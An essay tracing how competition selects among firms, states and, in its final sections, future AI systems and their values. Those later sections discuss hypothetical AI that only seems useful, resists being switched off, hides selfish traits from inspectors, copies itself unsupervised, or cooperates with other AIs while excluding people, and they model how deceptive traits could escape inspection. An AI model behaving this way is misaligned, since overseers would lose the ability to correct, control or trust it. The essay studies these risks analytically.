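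When the researchers returned about nine years after the experiment, the plants they had helped had dropped roughly half of the practices they had adopted. The practices had spread to other plants owned by the same firms, but few had spread between firms, even where owners could have made more money by copying their neighbours. Both findings are a serious problem for a forecast that the best methods will prevail.

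### Trade and the pace of selection

Opening an industry to foreign competition can remove weak firms much faster. Lower tariffs expose all firms to imports and give the most productive ones a chance to expand abroad. Syverson reports that many studies have confirmed these predictions.

Canada's free-trade agreement with the United States, which took effect in 1989, was a good test of selection. The economist Daniel Trefler compared Canadian industries that lost a lot of tariff protection with others that lost little. In the industries with the largest tariff cuts, employment fell by 12% as low-productivity plants shrank, and output per worker rose by 15%. These results are far stronger evidence of selection than the American figures for 1977 to 1987, and they suggest that weak firms survive partly because governments and distance protect them.

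### Has selection weakened?

Workers in the United States now move between firms less than they used to. Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2020), in *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity*, found that firms now adjust their workforces less when their productivity changes. A firm that becomes more productive hires fewer extra workers than it once would have, and one that falls behind sheds fewer. In an earlier version of the study, Decker and colleagues (2018) found that the response of young high-tech firms after 2000 was half to two thirds of its peak in the 1990s. The decline in worker movement does not seem to come from firms becoming more alike, because the 2020 paper also found that changes in productivity now differ more from firm to firm.

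Europe shows a similar trend. *Declining Job Reallocation in Europe* (Biondi, Inferrera and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 countries over roughly the past two decades. The rate at which jobs moved between existing firms fell in every country, by 21% on average. In many countries, hiring also became less responsive to productivity. Unlike in the United States, changes in productivity had become more similar across firms, which would slow the movement of jobs even if firms responded as strongly as before. In German manufacturing, the weaker response accounted for about 40% of the decline.

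The German data do not support rising hiring and firing costs as an explanation. Firms that became more productive increasingly raised their profit margins instead of cutting prices to win customers. They also switched to methods that needed less labour. A firm that does this can gain market share without hiring anyone, so job data alone could be misleading. However, Biondi and colleagues found that the movement of sales between firms had fallen about as much as the movement of jobs.

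Japan has moved in the opposite direction. Fukao and colleagues analysed records of about 237,000 firms a year between 1999 and 2020. Until the 2000s, productivity grew mainly because large firms improved, but since the 2010s the movement of resources between firms has become increasingly important.

The negative exit effect has continued, but nearly half of it came from productive firms that disappeared in mergers. Output per worker later rose at the firms that bought them, probably because the buyers invested in more equipment. Mergers make survival a poor measure of success, because a productive firm can disappear from the records while its factories and staff keep working under another name.

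## How far war and rivalry remove weaker states

Unlike firms, states compete without a government above them to enforce laws, and a state that falls behind its rivals risks conquest rather than bankruptcy. This is a reason to expect competition to remove weak states more reliably than it removes weak firms.

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz made this argument in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), partly by analogy with economics. Just as a firm must make a profit or risk failure, a state must protect itself or risk decline and destruction. Waltz disliked the word "rationality" and, like Alchian, did not assume that competitors calculate well. He relied instead on the results of competition, in which states that "conform to accepted and successful practices more often rise to the top" (quoted in *Reckless States and Realism*, 2009) and the rest fall behind. Leaders may often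 ignore the balance of power, but their states suffer as a result.

The sociologist Charles Tilly used the same reasoning to explain European history. He wrote that "war made the state, and the state made war." From the late fifteenth century, cannon, fortresses and large armies made war more expensive. Rulers who wanted to keep up had to tax and borrow more, which required officials, courts and records. A ruler with more land could pay for a larger army, take a neighbour's land and then pay for an even larger army, while the neighbour had less left to tax. Tilly argued that these rulers were trying to beat their competitors, and that they did not intend to build centralised states or usually foresee them.

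The number of independent political units in Europe fell from more than 1,000 around the years 900 to 1000 to about 30 in the twentieth century, according to Stuurman's *Millennium of European State Formation*. Figures for 1500 depend on what counts as a state. *War Did Make States* (Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues, 2023) cites Tilly's estimate of 200, while Duck of Minerva's *Recentering the Catholic Church in European State Transformation* gives as many as 500.

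States can merge through marriage and inheritance, so a fall in their number does not show that war was the cause. Cederman and colleagues describe work by Gorski and Sharma, who found that the number of ruling dynasties fell from twelve to five between 1300 and 1610. Gorski and Sharma attribute much of this fall to a change in inheritance, as families that had divided their lands among several sons began to leave everything to the eldest.

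### Why territorial states outlasted leagues of cities

By the early fourteenth century, Europeans had three promising ways to organise government. In territorial states such as France and England, a king claimed final authority within fixed borders. City-states such as Venice ruled the towns around them. Other cities formed leagues. The most powerful, the Hanseatic League, had 160 to 200 towns and controlled most of northern Europe's trade. Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional Selection in International Relations*, asked why the territorial states had overtaken the other two by about 1650.

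Greater wealth or size is not a good explanation. In the fifteenth century, Venice's revenue was 60% higher than France's, and money could buy an army because most soldiers were mercenaries. The Dutch Republic was a leading power in the seventeenth century with about 1.5 million people, no more than Venice had.

Spruyt's explanation is that kings were better at stopping their subjects from cheating one another. French kings cut the number of mints from about 300 to 30 by the early fourteenth century, which made money more reliable. The Hansa never managed to standardise its coins, weights or measures, because towns profited from manipulating their own. The towns also had reason to benefit from joint action without contributing, and some failed to send help when the league went to war.

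Foreigners could not rely on the league's promises either, because each town decided for itself whether to ratify a treaty. In 1437 the Prussian towns refused to sign a peace with England, but the league insisted that they still receive the English concessions. English negotiators later asked for a list of member towns to tell which ships were entitled to the league's privileges. The league refused, fearing that England would make separate deals with individual towns. A king could commit all his merchants at once, so rulers preferred to deal with other rulers.

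This preference affected which kinds of government could take part in diplomacy. At the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, the German princes refused to recognise the Hansa but let Bremen, Hamburg and Lübeck take part as separate cities. None of the three was a great power, so the princes were not choosing participants by strength alone. Spruyt accepts that the princes would have found it hard to exclude the Hansa at the height of its power.

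Territorial states also spread because people copied or joined them. German princes adopted their laws and administrative methods, and towns left the league for the protection of a prince. City-states lasted longer than the league, until Napoleon, partly because they had borders and could keep treaties. Elites who wanted to reform their city-states took Prussia and Russia as models.

On this account, the fitness of a territorial state depends on how many of its neighbours are also territorial states, much as the best side of the road to drive on depends on what other drivers do. Its success therefore need not mean that it was the best form of government, and Spruyt does not claim that it was. The Hansa declined for other reasons as well as its organisation, since trade routes shifted, ships improved, and the herring its merchants sold moved elsewhere.

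### Small states that survived

If war favoured large states, small ones should have disappeared as artillery and standing armies spread. Abramson (2016) tested this in *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State* by mapping European states from 1100 to 1790. He counted a territory as a state if it had its own executive, could collect taxes and was free of foreign occupation.

The average size of states more than doubled between 1400 and 1790, from about 33,000 to 71,000 square kilometres, but a few very large states account for the increase. The median state shrank from about 15,100 square kilometres in 1100 to about 290 in 1790, which is slightly smaller than Malta.

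Smaller states were also more likely to survive. Among states that had already lasted a century, Abramson found that those at the 75th percentile of size were about a third less likely to survive the next period than those at the 25th. This pattern did not change significantly during the centuries when war became more expensive.

States stayed small in the belt of towns from the Low Countries through the Rhineland to northern Italy, and large states formed where towns were scarce. Abramson argues that this happened because rich towns could pay for their own defence. Genoa is said to have raised 40,000 men in 1295, while the French army had about 14,000 at the end of the Hundred Years War.

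This pattern could also arise if small states were good at encouraging towns. To separate the two explanations, Abramson used changes in climate that made it easier to grow wheat. Better harvests could feed larger towns but had no obvious direct effect on borders. He divided the map into squares of 10,000 square kilometres and estimated that doubling a square's urban population raised the number of states in it by between 0.4 and 0.8.

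### How the largest states grew

Cederman and colleagues defended Tilly with Abramson's own maps. They objected that counting states gives a tiny free city as much weight as Russia. Instead, they measured the probability that two randomly chosen points in Europe belong to the same state. If s<sub>1</sub>, s<sub>2</sub> and so on are the states' shares of the land, this is:

concentration = s<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> + s<sub>2</sub><sup>2</sup> + …

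Concentration rose from 0.09 in 1490 to 0.23 in 1790, although the number of states fell only from 263 to 215.

This is compatible with Abramson's finding that the typical state was small. Suppose a continent has ten equal states, for a concentration of 10 × 0.1<sup>2</sup> = 0.10. One of them conquers four others, and the remaining five break up into 50 equal small states. Concentration rises to 0.5<sup>2</sup> + 50 × 0.01<sup>2</sup> = 0.255, while the median state shrinks to a tenth of its former size. Someone who predicted that one large state would rule half the land would be right, but would be badly wrong to predict that small states would disappear.

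To find out whether war caused the concentration, Cederman and colleagues matched border changes with 346 wars between states. Larger states gained more land than smaller ones, especially in wartime. States that had already gained land through war tended to gain more in later wars.

Their results also help explain why small states seemed to survive better in Abramson's figures, which combine wartime and peacetime disappearances. Small states were more likely than large ones to disappear in wartime but less likely to in peacetime, when many of the states that disappeared did so through dynastic unions.

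This is good evidence that war helped some states grow, but it does not show that conquest was the only route. Prussia and Russia grew mostly through war, while France gained slightly more land peacefully than through war. When Cederman and colleagues compared each state only with itself at other times, they could not distinguish the effect of earlier conquests from zero, though they did find a clear effect in a similar comparison within pairs of states. They also found little support for a drastic "Darwinian" process that worked only through conquest.

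The trend later reversed. Concentration stayed above 0.3 throughout the nineteenth century but fell after the First World War broke up the multinational empires. By the time the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia had collapsed, it was 0.17, about as low as in the early seventeenth century. Someone in 1900 who extrapolated from four centuries of consolidation would have been wrong about the twentieth century. To explain the reversal, Cederman and colleagues point to nationalism, which broke up large states, and to growing opposition to conquest.

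### European armies overseas

In *Empires of the Weak* (2019), J. C. Sharman disputed a common extension of Tilly's argument, that constant war gave Europeans superior armies, which they used to conquer much of the world. He argued that Europeans rarely used such armies overseas between about 1500 and the mid-eighteenth century. Their expeditions were usually small, and many worked for trading companies or for their own profit.

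The Spanish in Mexico relied on large numbers of indigenous allies, and epidemics weakened their opponents. In Asia, Europeans mainly controlled ports and sea routes and deferred to land powers such as the Mughal Empire. The Ottomans ruled much of south-eastern Europe. Sharman also doubted that rulers could easily learn from war which practices worked, because wars are infrequent and many things affect who wins.

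His argument is strongest for the early period. Europeans conquered most of Africa and much of Asia in the nineteenth century, when they had industrial weapons and transport. Standard data omit many of the states this eliminated. According to the Asian Review of Books' review of *Before Colonization*, the usual list has only 23 states in 1820, because it counts only those that had hosted both British and French diplomats. Charles Butcher and Ryan Griffiths count about 219. The number then declined, largely because of colonialism. *Introducing the International System(s) Dataset (ISD), 1816-2011*, which describes an earlier version of their data, puts the lowest point in 1912.

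Colonial conquest was therefore a strong case of competition removing states, but it does not show that war builds centralised ones. Griffiths (2025) reports that in nineteenth-century West Africa, South Asia and Southeast Asia, war and trade more often led to fragmentation. On the coast of Sumatra, income from pepper helped local rulers break away from the Sultanate of Aceh. Butcher and Griffiths think these regions differed from Europe because people, goods and ideas were harder to move. Where transport was poor, a ruler who tried to control distant provinces might spend more than he gained.

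### Which states have died since 1816

Fazal's *The Return of Conquest?* (2022) counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. Between 1816 and 1945, this happened about once every three years, or about 43 times in total. About a quarter of all states died violently in that period. But about half of the states that have died violently since 1816 later regained their independence.

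These figures probably leave out many state deaths. Fazal writes that there were about a third as many states then as now, or roughly 65, far fewer than Butcher and Griffiths find. *States and their international relations since 1816* (Butcher and Griffiths 2020) introduced version 2 of their data, which includes 482 states that existed at some time between 1816 and 2016.

Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, found only a tenuous relationship between a state's power and its survival. Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were much more likely to die than others. Each rival fears that the other will take the buffer first, and neither can convincingly promise to leave it alone. Austria, Prussia and Russia divided Poland among themselves between 1772 and 1795. Paraguay lost its independence in 1870 after a war with its neighbours Argentina and Brazil, and Japan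 annexed Korea after fighting both China and Russia.

Diplomatic recognition mattered too, as it had for the Hansa. Britain signed treaties with Indian states such as Sindh, Nagpur and Punjab but never set up diplomatic missions there, and later annexed all three. Fazal found that African and Asian states with only commercial agreements were more likely to die than Latin American and Middle Eastern states that hosted embassies and consulates.

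If states die mainly because of where they are, the survivors need not be better governed or better armed. That would be a problem for the argument that competition spreads better ways of governing, because a state cannot pass its location on to others and rivals cannot copy that location.

### Why conquest became rare

Violent state death almost stopped after 1945. North Vietnam absorbed South Vietnam in 1975, but when Iraq tried to annex Kuwait in 1990, an American-led coalition drove it out. Fazal also counts the American invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq as violent deaths, although the United States did not try to annex either country.

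Fazal attributes the decline mainly to a norm against taking territory by force, which the United Nations Charter made part of international law. She thinks some leaders no longer consider conquest at all, while others fear punishment or the wars that might follow. But several other things changed about the same time. Nuclear weapons made war between great powers far more dangerous. Growing trade let countries buy resources they might once have seized. The United States was also much stronger than its allies and wanted stable borders.

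These changes overlapped, so comparing the years before and after 1945 cannot show which mattered most. Trade alone seems insufficient, because it did not protect the Asian and African states that had commercial treaties with colonial powers. Nuclear weapons explain why great powers avoid fighting each other, but not why those powers have rarely annexed weak countries that have no nuclear ally. American power could be part of the reason, since a US-led coalition reversed Iraq's annexation of Kuwait in 1991.

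A norm against taking territory should also discourage small seizures, but Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, found that attempts to take parts of countries remained much more common than earlier research had suggested. Before 1945, attackers often started a war and then tried to occupy a large area. Since then, they have more often seized a small region, preferably one with few people and no garrison, hoping the other side will not fight for it. Altman concludes that governments are avoiding war rather than conquest itself, and that the decline of war explains the change in conquest. O'Mahoney (2024), in *The Ripple Effects of the Illegitimacy of War*, also finds that a norm about territory is not an adequate explanation.

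Altman's evidence is a serious objection to giving the norm most of the credit, but the objection is weaker for the conquest of whole states, which did decline. The norm may still matter most when an attacker wants to eliminate a recognised state.

Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In *Conquests Are Back*, Fazal (2025) describes the norm against conquest as "crumbling". In Columbia Law School's *Professor Monica Hakimi on Territorial Conflict and International Law*, Hakimi argues that the ban on annexation became so well established that people stopped seeing it as a distinct rule. Cederman and colleagues, however, saw Russia's difficulty in taking territory as a reminder that norms and nationalism make large conquests hard.

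Forecasts depend on which explanation is right. In Assadi's terms, a norm is a form of coordination and nuclear weapons are a defensive advantage. A norm can weaken within a few years if nobody enforces it, and American protection lasts only as long as the United States can and will provide it. Nuclear weapons would still deter the conquest of countries that have them, even if the norm disappeared.

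### How long selection between groups takes

Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson estimated in 1995 how quickly war could spread a custom that helps a group survive. They used anthropologists' records from New Guinea, where many small groups had often fought one another. When a defeated group disappeared, it was usually because its members had scattered and joined other groups, not because everyone had been killed. Between 1.6% and 31.3% of groups disappeared in a generation, depending on the region. The researchers concluded that a single beneficial custom would need roughly 500 to 1,000 years to spread this way.

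The odds formula shows why a custom takes so long to spread this way. Suppose groups with the custom never disappear, 10% of the other groups disappear each generation, and all surviving groups are equally likely to split and fill the gaps. The odds that a group has the custom then grow by a factor of 1/0.9 each generation. At that rate, the custom takes about 42 generations, or 1,040 years at 25 years each, to spread from 10% of groups to 90%. If 20% of the other groups disappear each generation, it takes about 490 years.

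These calculations assume that the custom protects groups completely. If 8% of groups with it disappear each generation, compared with 12% of groups without it, the same change takes about 2,500 years.

Fazal's figures imply a similar pace for states. If one of 65 states died every three years, the death rate was about 0.5% a year, or 12% a generation. At that rate, an institution that gave complete protection would need about 850 years to spread from 10% of states to 90%. In the 129 years from 1816 to 1945, it would have reached only about 18%. Colonial conquest may have removed states faster, but many of them later returned. Since 1945, deaths have been too rare for selection to have much effect. Schenoni, in *Bringing War Back In*, defends Tilly's argument for earlier periods but points out that both winners and losers survive today's wars.

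Waltz himself remarked that few states die, whereas many firms do. Also, when there are only five or six great powers, one lucky battle or incompetent ruler can outweigh a modest advantage in how a state is organised, just as genetic drift can outweigh a slight fitness advantage in a small population. There are also too few cases for rulers or historians to tell which traits caused success and which merely accompanied it.

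Imitation can change states much faster than conquest can. Peter the Great of Russia reorganised his army on Western lines in the early eighteenth century because of his wars with Sweden. In Price's equation, such a change belongs to the transmission term, because the same state survives with a different army. Quick imitation also makes states more alike, which leaves selection fewer differences to act on.

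Waltz could therefore be right that states will come to resemble successful ones, even if hardly any state dies. But the forecast then depends on what leaders choose to copy. Spruyt notes that people imitated successful states partly to gain legitimacy. A government can do this by adopting its neighbours' titles, laws and ceremonies, even if these do not make it stronger.

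## The argument that competition will select values after AGI

Selection among states and firms is slow, partly because they last for decades and new ones rarely copy the successful ones exactly. AI systems may be replaced sooner and copied exactly, so competition might shape their goals much faster than it has ever shaped human institutions. Early versions of the argument were about copies of human minds.

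### Minds that copy themselves

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom argued against what he called the Panglossian view, that evolution will keep producing things we value because it has done so until now. As part of this argument, he imagined uploads, programs that reproduce the workings of a particular person's brain. He thought nobody had good grounds for ruling out a disaster, though he did not predict one.

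People today do not behave in the ways selection would favour. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks at every opportunity, and hardly anyone does. Selection has had little time to change this. But an upload could make an adult copy of itself almost instantly, so the uploads most inclined to copy themselves would soon outnumber the rest.

Their incomes would then collapse. Suppose a million uploads each earn $100,000 a year, their number doubles every week, and their total income doubles every year. After ten weeks, about a billion uploads would each earn about $112 a year. Copying slows only when an upload can barely pay for the computer it runs on.

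Bostrom described two ways this pressure could remove what we value. In the first, uploads save money by buying mental skills such as arithmetic and language from separate suppliers, and eventually pay another supplier to make their personal decisions. Competition then favours collections of specialised modules that may not be conscious. In the second, the workers stay conscious but have no time to play or make friends.

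Bostrom doubted that art and play would survive as signals of ability, like a peacock's tail. Much display in nature attracts mates, which uploads would not need, and an auditor could inspect an upload's abilities directly. Some displays are also pure waste, such as the ceremonies at which Kwakiutl chiefs publicly destroyed their own wealth.

Robin Hanson started from the same technology in his book *The Age of Em* (2016) and reached a less bleak forecast. He also expected wages to fall close to the cost of running a copy, and most uploads to descend from a few hundred unusually productive people. But they would still have human minds, with friendships and love affairs. The two forecasts differ over whether whole minds would work better than modules copied separately. If they would, selection could only change which human personalities are common, rather than replace them with something that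 has no human personality. Bostrom allowed that a human-like combination of skills might prove most efficient, and nobody yet knows whether it would.

### A race for empty stars

Hanson had earlier applied selection to space travel in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). He assumed that colonists have varied or changeable values, that each colony makes its own plans, and that nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star before arriving there. In his model, colonists settle at a star, build up resources and launch small ships, which he called seeds, towards other stars.

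Suppose a colony launches N seeds and one in A survives the journey. The colony then founds N/A new colonies on average. If N/A is greater than 1, a frontier colony could launch earlier with fewer seeds and still replace itself, and its descendants would pull ahead. Launches at the frontier therefore get earlier until N/A falls to 1. For instance, if one seed in a thousand survives, frontier colonies launch as soon as they can build a thousand.

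Suppose two groups travel at half the speed of light and stop every 10 light years, so each trip takes 20 years. One group stays at each star for 30 years, only long enough to build more ships, and the other stays for 980. After 10,000 years, the first has travelled 2,000 light years and the second 100, so the first group has taken all the stars between those distances.

The result depends on the colonists failing to agree on limits. Hanson (2008) explicitly says that biologists can use selection to predict behaviour because living things coordinate only locally, and that how our descendants behave will depend on how strongly they coordinate. The model predicts what frontier colonists do, but it tells us much less about why they do it. Explorers, refugees and missionaries could all leave after 30 years, and selection at the frontier would not distinguish between them.

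### Races that every competitor would rather avoid

Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) brought the argument to a much wider audience. He used Moloch, a god to whom people sacrificed children, as a name for competition that forces people to give up what they care about to avoid falling behind.

One of his examples is a lake with 1,000 fish farms. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but the waste from each farm costs every farm $1. If nobody filters the waste, they all earn nothing. A filter costs $300 a month, so if everyone uses one, they all earn $700. But if one farmer switches off his filter, he earns $999 and the others earn $699. Each farmer gains $299 by switching his filter off, whatever the others do.

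Alexander thought that spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers and voters, and coordination had so far kept such races from consuming everything. He feared that new technology would weaken most of these restraints.

All 1,000 farmers would sign an enforceable agreement to use filters, since each would earn $700 instead of nothing. Two countries in an arms race would also sign one if both preferred smaller arsenals. Such a race can decide the long-run future only if the competitors remain unable to enforce agreements they all want. Better technology for checking compliance could make this less likely. Alexander's essay does not clearly separate these races from a harder case, in which one competitor likes the outcome and has no reason to sign.

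### From competition to selfish AI

Hendrycks (2023) applied the argument directly to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. He argued that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, so the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

Hendrycks supported the first premise by arguing that AI systems will meet Lewontin's conditions. They will vary, because armies, companies and private users want different things from them. New systems will resemble old ones, because developers reuse designs, data and training methods even when they train a system from scratch. Some systems will also spread more than others. At first people will select the systems, but he expected competition to make them hand over more and more decisions to AI, including those about the next generation of AI.

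The second premise depends on which traits help a system spread. Being useful helps, but so does merely appearing useful. Being hard to switch off helps a system last longer. A system told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught. These traits can spread even if no developer wants a dangerous system.

Selection has also produced much cooperation, but Hendrycks argued that the usual causes of cooperation would not protect people. Animals help relatives because relatives share their genes, and AI systems would be much more closely related to one another than to people. Animals also return favours, but a far more capable AI would gain little from any favours people could do for it. He compared this to the way people cooperate with each other but rarely with ravens.

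His definition of selfishness makes the conclusion easier to reach. It covers any behaviour that helps a system spread at the expense of people, whether or not the system has such a goal. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, counts an AI as selfish if it helps people build more intelligent systems that are harder to understand. By this standard, the tractors that replaced farm workers were selfish too, though they did not deceive anyone or resist being switched off. Evidence that AI is replacing workers therefore supports the claim that competition favours selfish AI in this broad sense much better than the claim that it favours AI that deceives people or resists being switched off.

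### Wild animals or domestic ones

Boudry and Friederich accept in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions. They reply that dog breeding also meets them, yet many breeds became gentle and obedient because breeders killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding.

Boudry and Friederich define domestication as human control over reproduction. By this definition, AI systems are domesticated as long as people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw. They argue that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in a broad sense to show that it applies to AI, then draws conclusions that hold only for unguided selection.

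AI differs from wild species in other ways too. Developers make large changes on purpose, whereas most mutations are small and undirected. Developers also borrow ideas from competitors, so a new system may have dozens of "parents".

Domesticated AI systems can still be dangerous. Some people breed dogs to fight, and an army might select the AI systems that are best at killing. A market can also produce results that none of its participants want. Boudry and Friederich answer this last worry with the example of aviation, where flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers. Security failures at Pan Am before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

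The comparison with aviation is weaker if the harm from AI falls on outsiders or is hard to see. Passengers choose their airline, crashes are widely reported, and regulators know the main ways an aircraft can fail. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI has many more uses and that its developers understand it less well. But they point out that farmers bred crops for thousands of years without understanding genes, though some of the potatoes they bred were poisonous.

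How much supervision is enough depends on how strongly the market rewards the dangerous trait. Suppose a deceptive streak wins a system 10% more customers in each product generation, and inspectors find and withdraw a fraction d of the systems that have it. The trait spreads if:

1.10 × (1 − d) > 1

The trait spreads if inspectors catch less than about 9.1% of the systems that have it. If they catch 5%, the trait goes from 1 in 1,000 systems to 999 in 1,000 in about 314 generations. If they catch 10%, it slowly disappears. So people can make every decision about which systems to release and still lose control of a trait that they too often fail to recognise.

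An AI that understands how people select it might hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system with a reason to do this must already be selfish. For selection to have made it selfish, the trait would have to grow over many generations without developers noticing and responding. They see no good reason to expect this, but they set aside the possibility that a system becomes deceptive in some other way.

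Boudry and Friederich also concede that AI systems could "go feral" by copying themselves without supervision and competing for money and computing power. They agree that if the copies also varied, selection would favour self-preservation and dominance, which could be a grave danger. They add that very intelligent systems might prefer to plan their own development rather than leave it to blind selection. But a system that plans only its own development does not control its competitors. If several systems did this, the ones whose plans led to the fastest growth would still gain on the rest.

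In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (August 2026), Heylighen goes further than Boudry and Friederich and concludes that AI systems have no inherent wish to survive or dominate. Organisms that lacked the drive to keep themselves alive left no descendants, but people select AI systems for usefulness, and the systems take their goals from users. He thinks selection for pleasing people makes AI systems submissive, which is dangerous in a different way because a chatbot may encourage a user's delusions.

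This is a good reason not to assume that AI inherits the drives of animals, but a less convincing reason to dismiss the danger. An AI might protect itself because it cannot finish a task once someone has switched it off. Heylighen answers that no system could list and remove every obstacle to its goal, from termites to sunspots. But to protect itself, an AI would only have to notice one obvious obstacle, such as an operator about to shut it down.

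### Work, values and strategy stealing

Even if AI systems reliably do what people ask, competition could still decide which people's goals prevail. It is easy to confuse three things: the work, the values that direct it, and what those values are about. When a man hires a nurse for his wife, the nurse does the work, his values direct it, and his wife is the one he cares about. AGI will probably make human work uncompetitive, since machines could do nearly all of it better and more cheaply, but human values could still direct the machines.

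Those values may be a competitive disadvantage partly because making an AI pursue a given goal reliably is expensive, though better engineering could reduce that expense. The goal itself may also be a disadvantage. For example, a company that refuses to pay bribes may lose contracts even if its AI follows instructions perfectly.

The strategy-stealing assumption implies that the second kind of cost need not matter much. The AI researcher Paul Christiano adapted the idea from game theory in 2019. In the board game Hex, the second player cannot have a strategy that guarantees a win. If one existed, the first player could place a piece anywhere and then use that strategy, since an extra piece never hurts.

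Suppose one AI wants to fill the universe with happy people and another wants to fill it with paperclips. Both need energy, factories and defences first. The first AI can copy whatever the second does to acquire these, and act differently only at the end. If the first AI starts with 90% of the resources, it should finish with about 90%.

The assumption can fail in several ways, and each needs particular circumstances:

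- Moral limits: a group that refuses to lie or kill is at a disadvantage if lying and killing pay, and if others do not punish them.
- Harmful methods: the most competitive strategy might require tyranny or great suffering. A group that cares about these would have to cause what it wants to prevent.
- Vulnerable people: a group that protects human bodies must defend air, food and water, which a rival made of software may not need. This matters if attackers can get through the defences.
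- Indifference to change: a group that does not mind what its successors value saves the cost of checking them. This matters if reliable checks are expensive.
- Persuasion: some values may win converts more easily than others, regardless of their merits. This requires powerful agents who are still open to persuasion.
- Haste: a group that stops to think may arrive too late. This requires early arrivals to keep what they take.

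The assumption also holds only if the competition eventually ends. The AI that wants happy people can postpone creating them while it builds factories, but if its rival never stops building, that AI can never safely start creating them. Unless the two divide the resources and defend their shares, the first must accept a shrinking share.

### Values that only expand

The hardest rival to copy is one that wants only to expand. Writers on the far future sometimes call such agents locusts. Suppose burning up an entire star system makes the next ships 1% faster. Locusts would burn it, but an agent that wants paperclips would hesitate because it needs the material. A group that wants happy people could copy the locusts only by destroying the places where those people would live.

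A 1% advantage in speed could be decisive. Suppose the two groups start 10 light years apart at the same time, expand in straight lines, and keep whatever they reach first. The slower group reaches a place first only if that place is at least 1.01 times as far from the locusts' starting point as from the group's own. These places form a sphere about 1,000 light years across, about a hundredth of the width of our galaxy, and the locusts get everything outside it.

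This can happen only if the fastest way to expand destroys what other groups want. If ships can reach their top speed without burning whole star systems, a group that wants cities can send ships just as fast and build its cities behind them. Locusts must also exist. Someone might create them deliberately, or goals might drift towards expansion because groups that value growth for its own sake gain a little on the others in each generation.

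The outcome also depends on how easy it is to defend a settled star. If it is easy, the slower group at least keeps its sphere. If attackers have the advantage, the slower group may lose its sphere as well, or spend most of its wealth on weapons. Some people expect defence to be easier in space, because an attacker has to move everything across enormous distances. Nobody has tested this, and it might not hold if an attacker could destroy a star without having to capture it.

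Unlike the fish farmers, locusts have nothing to gain by slowing down, so an agreement cannot solve this problem. Others would have to prevent anyone from creating locusts, or stop them while they were still weak. That would take extensive surveillance and control, and the people in control might become tyrants or stop all change, including improvement. In Assadi's terms, defence and a world government are both possible answers, but a world government carries these risks.

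A universe of locusts might still have some value. The locusts would need spaceships and considerable intelligence, and if any sufficiently intelligent mind is conscious, they would have experiences. It is much harder to say whether those experiences would be good. The locusts in the example are also the worst possible opponent. Good values are very unlikely to match every conceivable rival, but they only have to match the ones that come to exist.

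### Could harsh competition produce good values?

There is also a case for optimism about competition. No single species of plankton has taken over, despite harsh competition. Successful species create opportunities for others that eat them, resist them or use their waste. A world of competing AI systems might similarly contain many ways of living.

Competition also shaped human kindness. People who worked together could defeat or outproduce people who did not, and anger at cheats helped keep groups together. On this account, justice and loyalty are partly rules of thumb for maintaining cooperation. If AI systems face the same problems, they might arrive at similar rules, just as separate animal lineages independently evolved eyes.

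Cooperation pays under particular conditions. Suppose helping a partner costs c, receiving help is worth b, and the two will meet again with probability w after each meeting. If a partner stops helping anyone who once refused, someone who always helps gains (b − c)/(1 − w) in total, while someone who refuses gains b once. Helping pays if:

w × b ≥ c

If a helper gives up 1 unit and the partners have a 90% chance of meeting again, the recipient must gain at least 1.11 units for cooperation to last. The partners also need to remember each other or learn about each other's reputations, and to notice when somebody cheats. They need roughly equal power too, because a competitor strong enough to defeat all the others together can take what it wants.

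AI systems might meet some of these conditions better than people do. They could remember every past dealing, exchange information quickly and perhaps inspect one another's code. But they might not be roughly equal in power, especially if one system improves much faster than the rest. Systems with a single goal might also have less to trade than people, who want many different things.

Greater abilities could make moral rules unnecessary. People follow a rule such as "do not steal" partly because they cannot work out the consequences of every theft. A system that could might cooperate only when it calculated that cooperating was the better choice. Systems might not need trust if they could read one another's plans, or fairness between individuals if they could merge. Such a world could be peaceful and productive but contain little that we would recognise as morality.

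The optimistic case is therefore compatible with Hendrycks's warning, since he too expects AI systems to cooperate with one another. If an AI gains only 0.1 from people's help and loses 1 by helping them, helping isn't worthwhile no matter how many times they meet. Competition might produce a cooperative society of machines that leaves people out, unless the machines already care about people for other reasons.

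### What multiplies, and how fast

These arguments rely on different units of selection, and the pace of selection depends on the unit:

| Argument | What multiplies | Where variation comes from | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's uploads | Whole minds or mental modules | Learning and new combinations of modules | How soon a copy can pay for another |
| Hanson's colonists | Colonies and their plans | Differences in when and how they launch | Decades or more between launches |
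| Hendrycks's selfish AI | Designs and training methods | Changes by developers, later by AI systems | How often users replace one system with another |
| Locust values | Goals that each colony passes to the next | Deliberate creation or gradual drift | How much faster expansion makes them grow |
| Cooperation among AIs | Rules for dealing with others | Learning and imitation | How often partners meet and change their rules |

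Hendrycks suggests that millions or billions of AI generations could fit into a human lifetime. But a copy or an edit counts as a round of selection only if better versions have had time to outperform the others. A rare type with a 10% advantage needs about 145 rounds to take over. Those rounds take less than three minutes if a trading program's profits show which version is better every second, but 145 years if it takes a year to tell whether one AI manages factories better than another.

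Fast selection will therefore act mainly on traits that quick tests can measure. These tests can't measure a system's honesty over twenty years, so selection may change it only indirectly, raising or lowering it depending on how it correlates with the traits being selected.

Perfect copying creates another difficulty for the argument. Suppose twenty developers each build an AI with different goals, and every AI passes its goals on without error. Selection can then change how common each set of goals is, but it cannot create new ones. If none of the original AIs values only expansion, none of their successors will either. A gradual drift towards pure expansion requires goals to change slightly from one generation to the next, and an AI that cares about its goals has a reason to prevent those changes.

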